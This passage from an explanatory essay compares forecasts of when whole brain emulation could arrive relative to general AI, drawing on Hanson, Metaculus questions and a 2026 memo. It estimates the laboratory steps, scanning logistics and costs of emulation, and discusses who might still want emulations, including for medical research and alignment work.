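A slowdown in hardware would clearly change only the first two forecasts. Schons's would change if emulation turned out to need much finer detail. Nobody can tell how the survey respondents or the Metaculus forecasters would react, because neither group had to state its assumptions.

### Will AI come first?

Hanson used to expect emulation to arrive before programmers could write human-level AI, even if emulation took many centuries. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that AI written by programmers, including statistical methods, would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield at the past rate of progress. He also expected slower hardware gains to hold AI back in the coming decades.

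Some readers objected that AI would follow within hours of the first emulations, because emulated researchers would work quickly. Hanson replied that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, and progress in some fields grows only with the square root of their number. He imagined an economy that doubles every 15 years, with AI 300 years, or 20 doublings, away. If emulations arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain. Even if the emulations' economy doubled every month, AI would take another ten months, which fast emulations would experience as at least ten centuries.

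One reader commented that the post "has aged badly", which is true of its central estimate. Language models already outperform people at many mental tasks. Computer hardware did not limit them as Hanson expected, because their computation can also be split among many chips and companies spent far more on chips.

Almost all forecasters now expect AI to arrive before emulated minds. In July 2026, the median date on Metaculus was November 2030 for the first general AI system and September 2027 for a less demanding version, "weakly general" AI. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of coming first. The same page's date range for the first full human emulation begins in January 2042, 11 years after the median for general AI.

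The rules in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* help explain such a low figure. An emulation must be lasting and sane to count, and the question is void if neither an emulation nor another general AI exists by 2060, so forecasters can ignore the possibility that both take a century. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) examined whether emulation was plausible by 2063. Daniel Eth, one of its authors, later commented on the forecasting market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* that emulation had about a 3% chance of coming before any other general AI, mostly in cases where both take a long time.

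Emulation research could itself help AI arrive before emulated minds. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a partly successful project would probably give AI developers useful ideas long before it produced an emulation. But the effect may be small. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

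### From advanced AI to an emulation

The memo's author expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. After that, an emulation would take at least about another year, because however good the AI is, the laboratory work takes time. It has three main steps:

1. **Learning how neurons change (3 to 12 months).** Technicians grow neurons, stimulate them, then preserve them and measure what changed. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. Two batches might be enough if computer simulations can replace most experiments, but otherwise three or four would be necessary.
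2. **Testing on mice (2 to 4 months).** Researchers scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. Any serious mistake means repeating the work.
3. **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** Technicians prepare and image the tissue in parallel, and software reconstructs the wiring.

Each step depends on the one before, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The author considers about six months very optimistic and more than a year more realistic.

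The human scan looks especially hard to finish on schedule. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would take four or five days to embed in gel, expand, stain and image, including about an hour and a half of hands-on work. The hands-on work would occupy roughly 900 people for a year. Finishing the 16,000 machine-years of imaging in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 fast microscopes of a kind nobody has yet built. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The author thinks the instruments are simple enough to mass-produce, but even with AI's help, building the factories could easily take longer than the scan.

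Nobody knows how many measurements the first step needs. A million would cost about $100 million, 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and 10 billion could cost up to $1 trillion. Each measurement destroys the neuron, so it shows the neuron at only one moment.

The author most doubts that the learning rules would be accurate enough. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people think or learn, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out normal and gradually become a different person. In the worst case, it could be "effectively drunk or insane". A test lasting a few months would not detect changes that take years. The author suggests that a careful project might also emulate monkeys before scanning a human.

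Hardware would hardly delay a first emulation in this scenario. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needs the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, those chips could run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else, or 20 if 1% of them were used for emulation.

### How much could AI speed up neuroscience?

Schons's late-2040s forecast is much later than the memo's because it assumes that AI will speed up only some steps. The overall pace would still depend on dozens of others, many of which require years of hands-on training. The memo instead assumes AI better than any human scientist, robots to do the laboratory work and about $10 billion for equipment.

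Hanson's point about diminishing returns applies here too. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many artificial neuroscientists would make it ten times faster. The 23 years or so in Schons's forecast would then shrink to a little over two years, if no step had a fixed minimum length. That would be close to the memo's estimate. But the square-root rule is a rough summary of human research and may not hold for AI.

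Forecasters are much more doubtful. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), 76 users put the chance at 1%. If the memo is right about how long the work takes, most of them must expect that nobody will try very hard.

Research done before advanced AI arrives may not speed up brain emulation much. The memo estimates that everything the field achieves over the next 3 to 20 years would shorten the later work by only half a month to three months, because AI would quickly redo most of that research. The estimate is rough and would be too low if researchers discovered early which molecules a scan has to record.

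### Who would still want an emulation?

AI could also remove the main economic reason for building emulations. In the memo's comparison, a leading language model can write a 2,000-word document for three to nine cents, while an emulated person who took three hours to write it would cost about $120,000, over a million times as much. The GPUs for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

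Cheaper hardware would not close this gap, because it would make AI cheaper too. If hardware prices fell 200-fold, an hour of emulated thought would cost $200, but the language model's cost of a few cents would also fall 200-fold. A hardware slowdown would similarly raise the future cost of both. Emulations may therefore become cheaper than human workers without ever becoming cheaper than AI.

Engineers might narrow the gap by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. According to the memo, this could work for a few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less certain to work for copying how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. The training data might have to come from running the full emulation for years, which would be expensive and would raise moral questions about what it experienced.

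Some people want emulations for medical research rather than cheap labour. The Allen Institute hopes researchers could use them to study brain diseases and test drugs. A generic brain might be good enough for this, and a laboratory could accept a high price for short runs.

Others want to use emulations to make AI safer. The dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses emulating researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The emulated researchers could work faster than their human colleagues, and their human values might make them easier to trust than an artificial system. The memo's author doubts this, expecting that emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed and would probably arrive after the most important decisions about AI. The author also thinks engineers can inspect and test an AI system more thoroughly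 than a person.

The order could matter less if governments agreed to pause AI development once AI was good enough to help build emulations. The pause would have to last until the emulations were finished. If it had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, for example, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting a full year.

Hardware prices matter a great deal to people who hope to live on after death as emulations, because a cheaper AI is no substitute for them. At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation at human speed for a year would cost about $350 million. Lowering that to $50,000 a year would take about 13 halvings, or 26 years if the price halved every two years and 51 if it halved every four.
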